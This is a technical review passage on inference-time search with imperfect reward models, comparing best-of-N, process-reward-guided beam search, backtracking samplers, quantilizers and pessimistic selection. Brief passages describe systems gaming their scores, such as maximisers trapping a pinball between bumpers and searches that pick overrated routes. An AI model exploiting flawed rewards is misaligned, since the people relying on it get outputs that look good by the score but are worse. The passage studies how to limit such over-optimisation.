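The same study varied the scoring model and the sampler separately on prompts that specify how objects should be arranged. For spatial relations, such as a giraffe on the right, the unguided generator scored 0.26. Selecting among 195 independent images with ImageReward raised this only to 0.27, while LLaVA-OneVision, a larger model that can reason about the picture, raised it to 0.35. Beam search scored 0.30 with ImageReward and 0.36 with LLaVA-OneVision. Switching from ImageReward to LLaVA-OneVision therefore added 0.06 to 0.08, while switching from independent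 images to beam search added 0.01 to 0.03, although beam search needed only 54% as many runs of the image network. For colours, LLaVA-OneVision had no advantage, and in one test ImageReward did slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.82.

A score can also fail when the images differ from those the scoring model was trained on. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025) adapted an image generator to infrared pictures, but many of its outputs looked like ordinary black-and-white photographs. CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, was trained mostly on colour images, and in the paper's example it scored a poor infrared image above a realistic one.

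After Horstmann and colleagues retrained CLIP to tell infrared images from greyscale ones, it ranked the pair correctly. Choosing among 12 images with the retrained score lowered the FID, a measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 74.58 to 66.74. The new score therefore works in a small search. The researchers did not run the same search with the original CLIP, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from retraining.

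Some ranking errors barely lower the final score. *CachedSearch* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), a video generation method, makes rough drafts with about half the usual compute, ranks them with ImageReward and remakes only the winner at full quality. On 28% of prompts, the best of eight drafts was not the candidate that scored highest at full quality. But the average loss was only 0.056 ImageReward points, compared with 0.79 for a random choice, because most errors were between videos that were almost equally good.

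These errors were small and fell mainly on near-ties, whereas the glass routes in the robot example are bad but get top scores. The test also uses ImageReward's score for the full-quality video as the ground truth. ImageReward scores each frame separately, so it can miss a flaw in the movement in both versions, and the two rankings would then agree on the wrong video.

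## How search magnifies errors in the scores of unfinished plans

Best-of-N uses its score once, to choose among finished candidates. A search guided by step values uses them every time it decides which unfinished candidates to keep, and one bad decision can remove every plan that would have worked.

Scoring unfinished plans is worth this risk because it saves an enormous amount of computation. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and half of the steps the generator proposes are good. Only about one complete plan in $10^{15}$ has no bad step, so best-of-N has no realistic chance of finding one. A sampler with exact step values can reject each bad step as soon as it appears, so it needs two proposals per step on average, or about 100 in total. In Rohatgi and colleagues' terms, best-of-N needs the generator to cover whole good answers, while a step-by-step sampler only needs it to cover good next steps.

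If the step values are slightly unreliable and a plan that would have worked survives each selection 98% of the time, its chance of surviving all 50 selections is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 90% would take a survival rate of 99.8% per selection.

Early selections are usually riskier than late ones, because there is less of the plan to judge. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured this with a maths model and its matching process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution. The correlation between the score and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 sets of maths problems, choosing among eight finished solutions averaged 72.7% accuracy, and the best tree search averaged 71.9%. That difference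 could be due to chance, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight finished solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so better scoring could have helped both methods. The study covers only one generator and one reward model.

Training data may explain some of the errors. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that even a wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first serious mistake. Correct steps can therefore outnumber wrong ones in the data, and models trained on this data often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps.

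One remedy is to finish each candidate before scoring its next step, as *GPRM* (2026) does. This makes the step easier to judge but loses much of the saving in computation. With eight candidates at each of ten steps, the generator has to complete 80 solutions, compared with eight for best-of-8, though the later completions are shorter.

Better training can also help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several kinds of step value while keeping the generator and the beam search fixed. When the search tried 12 continuations of each partial solution, the paper's new step values beat values trained only on final answers by 4.9% on both maths benchmarks. The advantage was largest in the wider searches, where there were more candidates to rank.

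### When repeated sampling overtakes guided search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. They tested two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH problems. To score steps, they used either a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, or a process reward model. They counted a problem as solved if any returned solution was correct.

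With one solution per problem, guided search was usually well ahead. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points. But repeated sampling was ahead when each method generated 16 solutions, and it led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the value model at only four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Level 5 problems are the hardest, and the last column shows the results when the researchers left them out of training.

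| Step score | Solutions per problem | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Guided search fell furthest behind on harder problems, where it should help most. When the search guided by the value model failed to solve a problem, 77% to 89% of the time, depending on the generator and benchmark, it had at some point generated partial solutions that could still succeed and discarded them all. The other failures happened because the generator had not produced a usable step.

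This way of counting favours repeated sampling, because a system that returns one answer still has to find the correct one among the 32. It matches real use when answers can be checked exactly, as in theorem proving. Yu and colleagues did not test larger reward models or more training data, either of which might delay the crossover.

The search kept at least one usable partial solution more often when it picked them at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, than when it always took the top-scoring ones. The improvement reached 11.8 percentage points on problems of a difficulty missing from the training data. The researchers measured individual selections, so the result does not show how many more problems the search would solve.

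### Why dead ends get the highest scores

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how a search discards all its good options. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. Otherwise it is a dead end. In their model, the learned step value equals the true value plus a limited bias and random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a search keeps only the top-scoring candidate, the probability that it keeps a dead end is at least

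$$\Phi(a)^{n_+}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(a + \frac{\Gamma}{\sigma}\right)^{n_-}\right]$$

for any number $a$. Here $n_+$ is the number of viable candidates, $n_-$ is the number of dead ends, and $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. $\Gamma$ is the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over any dead end before the noise. The first factor is the chance that noise lifts no viable candidate above a cutoff, and the second is the chance that it lifts at least one dead end past them.

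Suppose every viable candidate is better than every dead end by $2\sigma$. With one viable candidate and 15 dead ends, the bound implies a failure rate of at least 20%. Direct calculation gives the actual rate, about 41%, and the other figures in the table.

| Viable candidates | Dead ends | Candidates kept | Chance of keeping only dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 41% |
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 11% |
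| 2 | 30 | 1 | 29% |
| 1 | 31 | 1 | 52% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1% |

The quality of the generator makes the largest difference. If half of its proposals are viable instead of one in 16, the failure rate drops from 41% to 1% with the same step values. Drawing more candidates helps if it adds viable ones in proportion, but hurts if it adds only dead ends. Keeping four candidates instead of one also helps, because the search then loses the viable candidate only if four dead ends outscore it.

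The risk grows as a solution gets longer, because the search has to avoid this mistake at every step. In the model, the risk grows even if the scores become more accurate at later steps.

Joo and Klabjan also propose a selection rule, maximin search. It assumes that similar partial solutions have similar scoring errors, so keeping several near-copies risks having all of them fail for the same reason. To choose a set $S$ of $m$ candidates, it maximises

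$$\sum_{i\in S} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S} K_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is a candidate's score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two candidates, from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. The constant $B$ limits how large the shared errors can be. The researchers prove that the second term is the largest total error the chosen set could have under these assumptions. The rule therefore picks the set with the best guaranteed total value.

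For example, suppose two almost identical partial routes towards the glass partition score 0.90 and 0.88, and a very different one towards the side corridor scores 0.70. The search can keep two, and $B$ is 0.5. The two glass routes total 1.78, and subtracting a penalty of $0.5\sqrt{4} = 1$ leaves 0.78. The better glass route and the corridor route total 1.60, and subtracting a penalty of $0.5\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ leaves 0.89. Maximin search therefore keeps the second pair, while ordinary beam search would keep both glass routes.

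In tests with two small generators, four maths benchmarks and two search sizes, the researchers report that maximin search improved accuracy by an average of 17–35% over ordinary guided beam search. It had the best accuracy in 14 of the 16 settings, including four ties. The accuracies in their results table suggest smaller average gains, from about 3% to 28% depending on the generator and search size. Most of the improvement comes from two competition benchmarks with only 30 problems each. On the two larger benchmarks, the relative change ranged from a loss of 0.2% to a gain of 6.1%. The improvement is still useful because the rule needs no training and adds about 0.3% to the running time.

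### Small errors that add up

Step values can also cause problems without leading to any dead ends. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with strings of the letters a, b and c. The generator picks each letter with equal probability, and the reward accepts any string that contains no c. The correct target is therefore a string in which each letter is equally likely to be a or b.

The exact step value of a partial string is the probability that the generator will finish it without a c. With $h$ letters written out of $H$, this is $(2/3)^{H-h}$ if there is no c so far, and zero otherwise. Now suppose the learned step value is too high by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ whenever the latest letter is an a. A sampler that chooses letters in proportion to these values will pick a with probability

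$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chance of an a is 52.4% instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice in one letter, but it accumulates over a long string. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The distance between the sampler's distribution and the target is about 0.19 for strings of length 100 and 0.98 for strings of length 10,000. The longer strings contain about 5,238 a's on average instead of 5,000, almost five standard deviations too many.

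All of these strings are still acceptable, so measuring the success rate would not reveal the error, which affects the variety of the outputs. Keeping the distance at 0.19 for strings of length 10,000 would require step values about ten times more accurate.

A delay can do more damage. In a second example, the generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and the reward is the share of ones. The target tilts the generator so that 73% of the digits are ones. If each step value arrives one digit late, it is the same for both possible next digits, so the sampler chooses ones 50% of the time, just as it would without guidance. The late values correctly show whether the previous digit was a good choice, but the sampler would have to go back and change that digit to use them.

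Beam search can fail even when the step values are exact averages of future reward. Suppose an answer has 20 binary digits. If the first is 1, the reward is always about 0.002. If the first is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore about 0.002 after a 1 and 0.001 after a 0, so beam search drops every answer that starts with 0, even if it keeps 512 partial answers at a time. A sampler that draws answers in proportion to their probability times their reward would start with 0 a third of the time, and those answers would always get the full reward.

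### Going back to fix a bad step

Rohatgi and colleagues propose value-guided backtracking (VGB), a sampler that can remove tokens as well as add them. It moves at random through the tree of partial outputs. For a partial output $x$, let $V(x)$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the generator's completions, and let $\hat V(x)$ be the learned estimate of $V(x)$. $V$ is the step value from earlier, on an exponential scale. For a yes-or-no constraint, $V(x)$ can be the probability that a completion satisfies it.

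The sampler starts with an empty output and repeats these steps:

1. With probability one half, stay in place. This is a technical device that helps the random walk settle down.
2. Otherwise, give the option of deleting the last token a weight of $\hat V(x)$.
3. Give the option of adding token $t$ a weight of $p(t \mid x)\,\hat V(xt)$, where $p(t \mid x)$ is the generator's probability for that token.
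4. Choose one of these options in proportion to its weight.

In the letter example, the inflated values still make the sampler add an a too often, but they also make it delete a's too often. When it moves from a string ending in a, it deletes the last letter about 51.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for a string ending in b.

The two effects cancel for finished strings. To see why, give each connection in the tree a weight, where $p(xt)$ is the generator's probability of writing the whole of $xt$ from the start:

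$$W(x, xt) = p(xt)\,\hat V(xt)$$

In effect, the sampler chooses among the connections at its current position in proportion to these weights. Over a long run, such a random walk visits each position in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A finished output $y$ has only one connection, to the same output without its last token. If the final score is exact, that connection has weight $p(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, which is the reward-tilted distribution up to a constant factor. This weight does not include the learned step values for partial outputs, so errors in those values cannot change how often the sampler visits one finished output compared with another.

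They do change how long it takes. If every step value is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth, the number of moves needed to get close to the target grows in proportion to

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Errors of up to 10% increase this by a factor of 1.5, and errors of up to a factor of two increase it by a factor of 16. The walk may be at an unfinished output when it stops. The basic version therefore needs repeated runs, which raise the total to about $H^3$, but a small change brings it back to $H^2$. Best-of-N is far slower on this kind of task. For strings of length 100, the generator would need about $4 \times 10^{17}$ draws on average to produce one without a c.

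A step-by-step sampler without backtracking needs only 100 moves for the same string, so VGB is worth the extra time only if the errors matter enough. Rohatgi and colleagues also tested VGB with trained step values. On the letter task, it came closer to the target than the sampler without backtracking, and its advantage grew with string length. When a small language model wrote tests for a Python function, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92 to 70 but did not improve the mix of data types. Rohatgi and colleagues note that most of the benefits required extra computation.

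VGB can only delete the latest token, so fixing an early mistake means erasing everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction. A masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden and reveals them in any order, and the paper's sampler can hide any token again. In a test on repairing faulty bracket sequences, where one early error can make the whole sequence invalid, this sampler repaired 99.4% of the sequences, while the original VGB repaired 25.6%.

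The table gives success rates for generating new outputs. For molecules and DNA, success means scoring at least as well as the top 5% of the unguided generator's outputs. For proteins, it means closely matching a required shape. Best-of-16 and the backtracking samplers were given similar amounts of compute. The backtracking sampler with momentum tends to keep moving in the same direction, so it spends less time adding and removing the same tokens.

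| Sampler | Sudoku | Molecules | DNA | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 92.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| Best-of-16 | 99.3% | 41.0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Step values, no backtracking | 86.9% | 39.1% | 5.8% | 15.0% |
| Backtracking | 92.0% | 61.3% | 41.1% | 62.0% |
| Backtracking with momentum | 100% | 90.6% | 70.5% | 82.0% |

On Sudoku, guidance without backtracking did worse than no guidance. Its step value checked only whether a partial grid had already broken a rule, so it could not detect a grid that was legal but impossible to finish. With the same step value, backtracking with momentum solved every puzzle. Basic backtracking did worse than best-of-16 on three of the four tasks, so backtracking alone is not enough if the sampler wastes too many moves.

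### Backtracking in diffusion planners

Robot routes consist of continuous coordinates, so a sampler can't backtrack by deleting one token at a time. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) extends backtracking to diffusion models by moving between levels of noise. At each of several chosen levels, the sampler can denoise the plan further or add noise to return to an earlier level. If a route has started to form in the wrong corridor, adding noise can make it vague enough to take a different one.

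The target is preserved for the same reason. Moves between two noisy levels use the step values at both ends, but the connection to a finished plan uses only the final score. This also requires the step that adds noise to be the exact statistical reverse of the step that removes it. A mismatch can shift the target, and running the sampler for longer won't correct the shift.

Jeon and Tao tested this on a two-dimensional problem with a known target. With badly distorted step values, the distance between the samples and the target fell from 2.78 after each chain produced 512 finished samples to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 achieved with exact step values. Particle resampling and gradient guidance kept producing the wrong mix of samples. So did an existing method that also adds noise back but lacks the same rule for choosing moves.

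They then planned collision-free movements for groups of robots in four simulated settings, two with 16 robots and two with four. All the samplers used gradient guidance. The table gives the share of joint plans that succeeded at the largest computing budget.

| Sampler | Success rate |
|---|---|
| New backtracking method | 84.8% |
| ABCD (also returns to noisier plans) | 71.2% |
| Best-of-N with guided plans | 67.6% |
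| Depth-first search (also returns to noisier plans) | 60.1% |

The new method used fewer model evaluations on average than the others at this budget. At low budgets, however, it did worse than ABCD and depth-first search, probably because evaluating the step values used too much of the computation. These results are good evidence that a better sampler can greatly improve robot planning, but weaker evidence for the theory, because the practical planner uses search shortcuts that the guarantee does not cover.

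An image generation test suggests that returning to an earlier level helps because adding noise to a promising image keeps some of what the search has achieved. With the same target budget and gradient guidance, continuing from images the search had found gave an average preference score of 45.6, while restarting from pure noise gave 39.2.

### Errors that backtracking cannot repair

The guarantee depends on an exact final score. Suppose the office robot can check finished routes in an accurate simulator, but uses the critic that misreads glass to score unfinished ones. A backtracking sampler will start towards the partition too often and waste time there. If it runs long enough, it will still return route A only 28% of the time, which is the correct rate.

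If the critic also provides the final score, the sampler's target is wrong, and the figure will be 89% no matter how long the sampler runs. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that stronger guidance amplifies such errors. The critic's three-point error makes route A's weight 20 times too high when $\beta$ is 1 and 403 times too high when $\beta$ is 0.5.

An "exact" final score often means only that the sampler can compute the chosen score exactly. A completed Sudoku grid either follows the rules or doesn't, so its score is the true reward. In the DNA task, however, the final score is another model's prediction of how active the sequence will be. Backtracking can correct errors in the step values that estimate this prediction, but not errors in the prediction itself.

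Later scores also cannot correct some errors in step values. If a learned step value is zero for a partial plan that could succeed, the sampler will never enter that branch. The proofs exclude this case with the condition that every useful partial output has a value above zero. A designer can prevent the error by giving every partial plan a small minimum value, unless the plan has definitely broken a rule.

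When no exact final score is available, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. VGB will still give most of the target's typical answers a reasonable chance of appearing if the step values are accurate on average along the paths to those answers. As with final scores, accuracy on the generator's usual outputs is not enough. The researchers construct a task in which the entire error in the learned values lies on a path that the generator almost never takes. With 40 tokens, the average relative error on the generator's outputs can be about one in a million, yet the best answer, which should appear at least half the time, has at most a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, whatever sampler the designer uses.

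## Choosing how hard to search against an imperfect reward

A designer who can't improve a score can still limit how hard the search optimizes it. In the glass example, with the same generator and critic, best-of-N succeeds 83% of the time with 14 candidates and almost never with 1,000. Besides drawing fewer candidates, three other rules limit the search by using the same scores differently. With the right setting, each of them beats best-of-N in this example, even when best-of-N uses the best number of candidates.

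### Four rules for the same score

To compare the rules, suppose the 20% of routes that reach the dock score 0.9, the 79% that are plainly bad score 0, and the 1% that run into glass score 1. The true reward is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise.

Best-of-N draws N candidates and selects the one with the highest score, $\arg\max_i \hat r(x_i)$. It uses only the order of the scores, so it relies on the top candidates being ranked correctly. Once N is large enough for the draws to include a rare overrated candidate, best-of-N has no protection against selecting it.

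Sampling from the reward-tilted distribution, $p(x)\exp(\hat r(x)/\beta)/Z$, also uses the size of the scores. An error of size $e$ multiplies a candidate's weight by $\exp(e/\beta)$, so the method relies on errors being small compared with $\beta$. Even when the score is perfect, the method gives up some reward to stay close to the generator.

A *quantilizer* ranks the generator's proposals by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$:

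$$Q_q(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Sampling at random from the top-scoring fraction of candidates assumes that most of that fraction is good and that the generator's own mistakes are tolerable on average. It ignores score differences within the fraction, so it wastes useful information when the score ranks the best candidates correctly.

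Pessimistic selection, which Huang and colleagues propose, gives each candidate the probability

$$\pi_\beta(x) = p(x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

The cutoff $\lambda$ is set so that the probabilities add up to one. Candidates below the cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight rises linearly rather than exponentially. This rule assumes that the score's mean squared error on the generator's outputs is small. It loses reward whenever a rare, very high score is correct.

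The table shows how each rule performs in the glass example. The second column gives the largest factor by which a rule can multiply the generator's probability of any one candidate, for scores between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Largest factor | Best setting | Success | Too strong a setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $N$ | $N = 14$ | 83% | $N = 100$ | 37% |
| Reward-tilted distribution | $e^{1/\beta}$ | $\beta = 0.15$ | 90% | $\beta = 0.02$ | 12% |
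| Quantilizer | $1/q$ | $q = 0.21$ | 95% | $q = 0.02$ | 50% |
| Pessimistic selection | $1 + 1/\beta$ | $\beta = 0.19$ | 95% | $\beta = 0.002$ | 48% |

All four methods fail if the designer sets them too strong. The quantilizer and pessimistic selection do best because they treat a score of 0.9 almost like a score of 1, and good routes outnumber glass routes 20 to 1.

The ranking of the methods depends on the kind of error. If the critic gave glass routes a 3 instead of a 1, best-of-N and the quantilizer would do as well as before, because the order of the routes would not change. The best result from the reward-tilted distribution would fall from 90% to 34%, and the best from pessimistic selection would fall to 86%. But if a few of the good routes were far better than the rest and the critic ranked them correctly, a random pick from the top 21% would usually miss them.

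### What a quantilizer guarantees

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most ten times as much on average as sampling from the generator. The proof takes one line. Let $c(x) \ge 0$ be a cost that the score leaves out. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_x Q_q(x)\,c(x) \le \sum_x \frac{p(x)}{q}\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]$$

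Suppose every collision with the partition costs €1,000. The unguided generator hits it on 1% of trips, for an average of €10 per trip, so a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most €100 per trip on average, however bad the score is. The critic that misreads glass reaches that maximum because it puts every glass route in the top tenth.

Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee of this kind. If a rule raises some candidate's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$, the whole hidden cost could fall on that candidate. A discussion titled *Explained simply quantilizers* treats this theorem as the important part and describes best-of-N as a simpler rule that is almost as good. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer can both raise a candidate's probability by at most a factor of ten, but on average best-of-10 returns a candidate at the 91st percentile of scores and the quantilizer one at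 the 95th.

The guarantee covers only errors in which the score leaves out some harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyzes other kinds of error. If the score can overrate a candidate by only a limited amount but underrate it by any amount, the best guarantee comes from either picking the highest-scoring candidate or sampling from the generator unchanged. If the score can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only sampling from the generator unchanged has any guarantee.

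The limit also covers only a single choice. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and they are risky inside a step-by-step sampler for the same reason. Choosing from the top half at each of ten steps can double a plan's probability each time, making the complete plan up to 1,024 times as likely, so it's safer to apply the rule once, to finished plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop and playing video pinball. The scores were simple hand-written stand-ins for the true reward: how far right the car was, how far the robot leaned forward, and the points in the pinball game. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations. Systems trained to maximise the same scores exploited them on all three tasks, for example by trapping the pinball between two bumpers, and got a lower true reward than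 the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee.

Training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply to readers in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. Searching at the time of use avoids that problem, because the sampler can draw 200 routes and pick one at random from the 20 with the highest scores.

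### How pessimistic selection works

The formula for pessimistic selection is the exact solution to a trade-off between the average score and a penalty for straying from the generator, like the one behind the reward-tilted distribution. The penalty here is $\beta$ times the *chi-squared divergence*, which squares the ratio between the new and old probabilities:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,p) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\left[\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

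This penalty is useful because it limits how much error the selected candidates can contain. With $\varepsilon^2$ as the score's mean squared error on the generator's outputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,|\hat r - r^*|\,\big] \le \sqrt{\big(1 + 2\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,p)\big)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

A rule with a large divergence could therefore be relying on large scoring errors, even if the score is accurate on typical outputs. Penalising the divergence amounts to assuming that some of those errors exist. Maximin search applies similar caution to sets of partial solutions.

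To sample from this distribution, Huang and colleagues use rejection sampling:

1. Draw N candidates from the generator and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the weights $\max\{0, (\hat r - \lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 over the draws.
3. Calculate the largest possible weight, $M = (R - \lambda)/\beta$, where $R$ is the highest possible score.
4. Go through the candidates in order, accept each with a probability of its weight divided by $M$, and return the first one accepted.
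5. If the sampler accepts none of them, return one more unguided draw.

In the glass example with $\beta = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.43 and $M$ is 5.7. The sampler always accepts a glass route, accepts a good route 82% of the time and never accepts a plainly bad one. It needs about six draws on average and succeeds 94% of the time. At this $\beta$, sampling the reward-tilted distribution by the same method could take around $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) draws.

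In best-of-N, N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of the selection, whereas pessimistic selection sets them separately. More draws make the estimate of $\lambda$ more accurate and the sampler less likely to run out of candidates, but they don't change the target distribution. With 1,000 candidates, pessimistic selection still succeeds about 94% of the time, whereas best-of-N almost always picks a glass route.

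The guarantee has the same form. Apart from constant factors, once N is large enough, regret is at most

$$\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2} + \beta\,C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

where $C$ is the coverage number, and N does not appear. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes all three terms equal and matches the lower bound for any algorithm. In the glass example, $C$ is 5 and $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.012, which gives a $\beta$ of about 0.05 and a success rate of 93%. A designer rarely knows either number, so in practice $\beta$ still needs tuning. Results can also fall as N grows if they start out better than the bound, but they can't fall below it.

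The experiments suggest that pessimism improves accuracy with a weak reward model and can reduce it with a strong one. The table repeats the earlier comparison with Mistral-7B as the generator instead of Phi-3-Mini. The figures are again percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single unguided answer.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
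|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | 4.2 | −20.1 | 10.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 22.5 | 25.4 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| LLAMA-RM | 58.3 | 57.3 | 133.1 | 129.6 |
| ARMO-RM | 63.7 | 53.2 | 102.1 | 91.4 |

Pessimistic selection turned clear losses into gains with OASST, but gave up about 10 points on GSM8K with ARMO-RM. On a sample question with answers from another generator, the answers ARMO-RM scored highest were all correct, so taking the maximum was safe and pessimism was counterproductive.

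The comparison gives pessimistic selection an advantage, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ but left N at 8,192. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N did about as well. As with Phi-3-Mini, the choice of reward model mattered more than the selection rule. It changed the best-of-N result by 76 points on GSM8K and 153 on MATH.

### Feeding good answers back to the generator

*Sequential reward filtering* changes what the generator proposes. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025), a language model answers a question repeatedly. Whenever an answer scores above a threshold $\gamma$, the system adds it to the prompt for later attempts. It finally returns the highest-scoring answer.

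Their theory treats the language model as a mixture of styles from its training data. Suppose a careful style makes up 10% of the mixture and gives the right answer 30% of the time, while a hasty style makes up the rest and gives it 3% of the time. The first attempt is right 5.7% of the time. A right answer in the prompt is evidence for the careful style, so that style's share rises to 53% and the next attempt is right 17% of the time. With two right answers in the prompt, accuracy rises to 28%, but it can't exceed the careful style's 30%.

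The same feedback can strengthen a mistake. Suppose the score accepts a wrong answer that the hasty style gives 20% of the time and the careful style 2%. Putting that answer in the prompt cuts the careful style's share to about 1%, and the next attempt is right only 3.3% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every answer above the threshold is more likely under the best style. It also defines regret by the score itself, so it doesn't protect against reward error. Yu and colleagues warn that a misspecified reward could steer later answers towards its flaws, and suggest filtering by a cautious lower estimate of the reward.

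They tested the method on five maths and science benchmarks with two small Qwen3 models, keeping up to three accepted answers in the prompt. It beat both best-of-N and a version that kept recent answers without filtering them, though on three of the benchmarks the other methods caught up as the number of attempts grew. On 500 maths problems, thresholds of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 gave almost the same accuracy, while 0.90 and 0.99 were noticeably worse. With a different reward model that scored only whole answers, accuracy fell slightly at the largest budgets. The researchers suspect over-optimisation, which would be unsurprising because the last step is still to pick the highest-scoring answer.

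### When staying close to the generator does not help

Designers often penalise KL divergence in the hope that a sampler close to the generator can't exploit the reward much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail if the reward has *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of a score above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(\hat r > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

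If the generator's scores have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some distribution within the limit has an average score that reaches the target. Such a distribution can be built by raising the probability of scoring above a cutoff $t$ to $c/t$, for a constant $c$. As the cutoff rises, extreme scores become less frequent but larger by the same proportion.

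Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1, and let $c = 10$.

| Cutoff | Chance under the generator | New chance | Gain in average score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 20 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 20 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 20 | 0.00015 | 50 |

In the last row, the average score rises by 20 points with almost no KL divergence. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most 0.00001, because 99.999% of outputs come from the same distribution as before. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise their average by at most 0.017.

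The result holds even when errors depend on true quality. It applies to a language model whose score depends only on the finished text. The conclusion that true reward does not improve also requires the true reward to have light tails, because a tiny KL divergence can then change its average only slightly.

Heavy tails affect the four rules differently. The reward-tilted distribution does not exist, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$. In a finite batch of candidates with a few extreme scores, tilting gives nearly all the weight to the highest one, so it behaves like best-of-N. A chi-squared penalty is more robust, since the chi-squared divergence in the table stays at 50 as the KL divergence vanishes. With a heavier tail, such as $1/t^{1.5}$, the chi-squared divergence would vanish too.

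A quantilizer limits hidden costs however heavy the tail of the reward error, but its benefit can disappear. Kwa and colleagues analyze picking at random among candidates that score above a threshold, assuming that error and true reward are independent. If the error has a heavy, well-behaved tail and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true reward falls back to the generator's average as the threshold rises, because a very high score then indicates only a large error.

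If the true reward and the score's error are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. Independence is a stricter condition than unbiased errors, and the result can fail without it. Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for candidates more than one point from the average, and has unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The highest scores then go almost entirely to near-average candidates with large positive errors, so as the KL penalty weakens, the average true reward returns to the generator's average.

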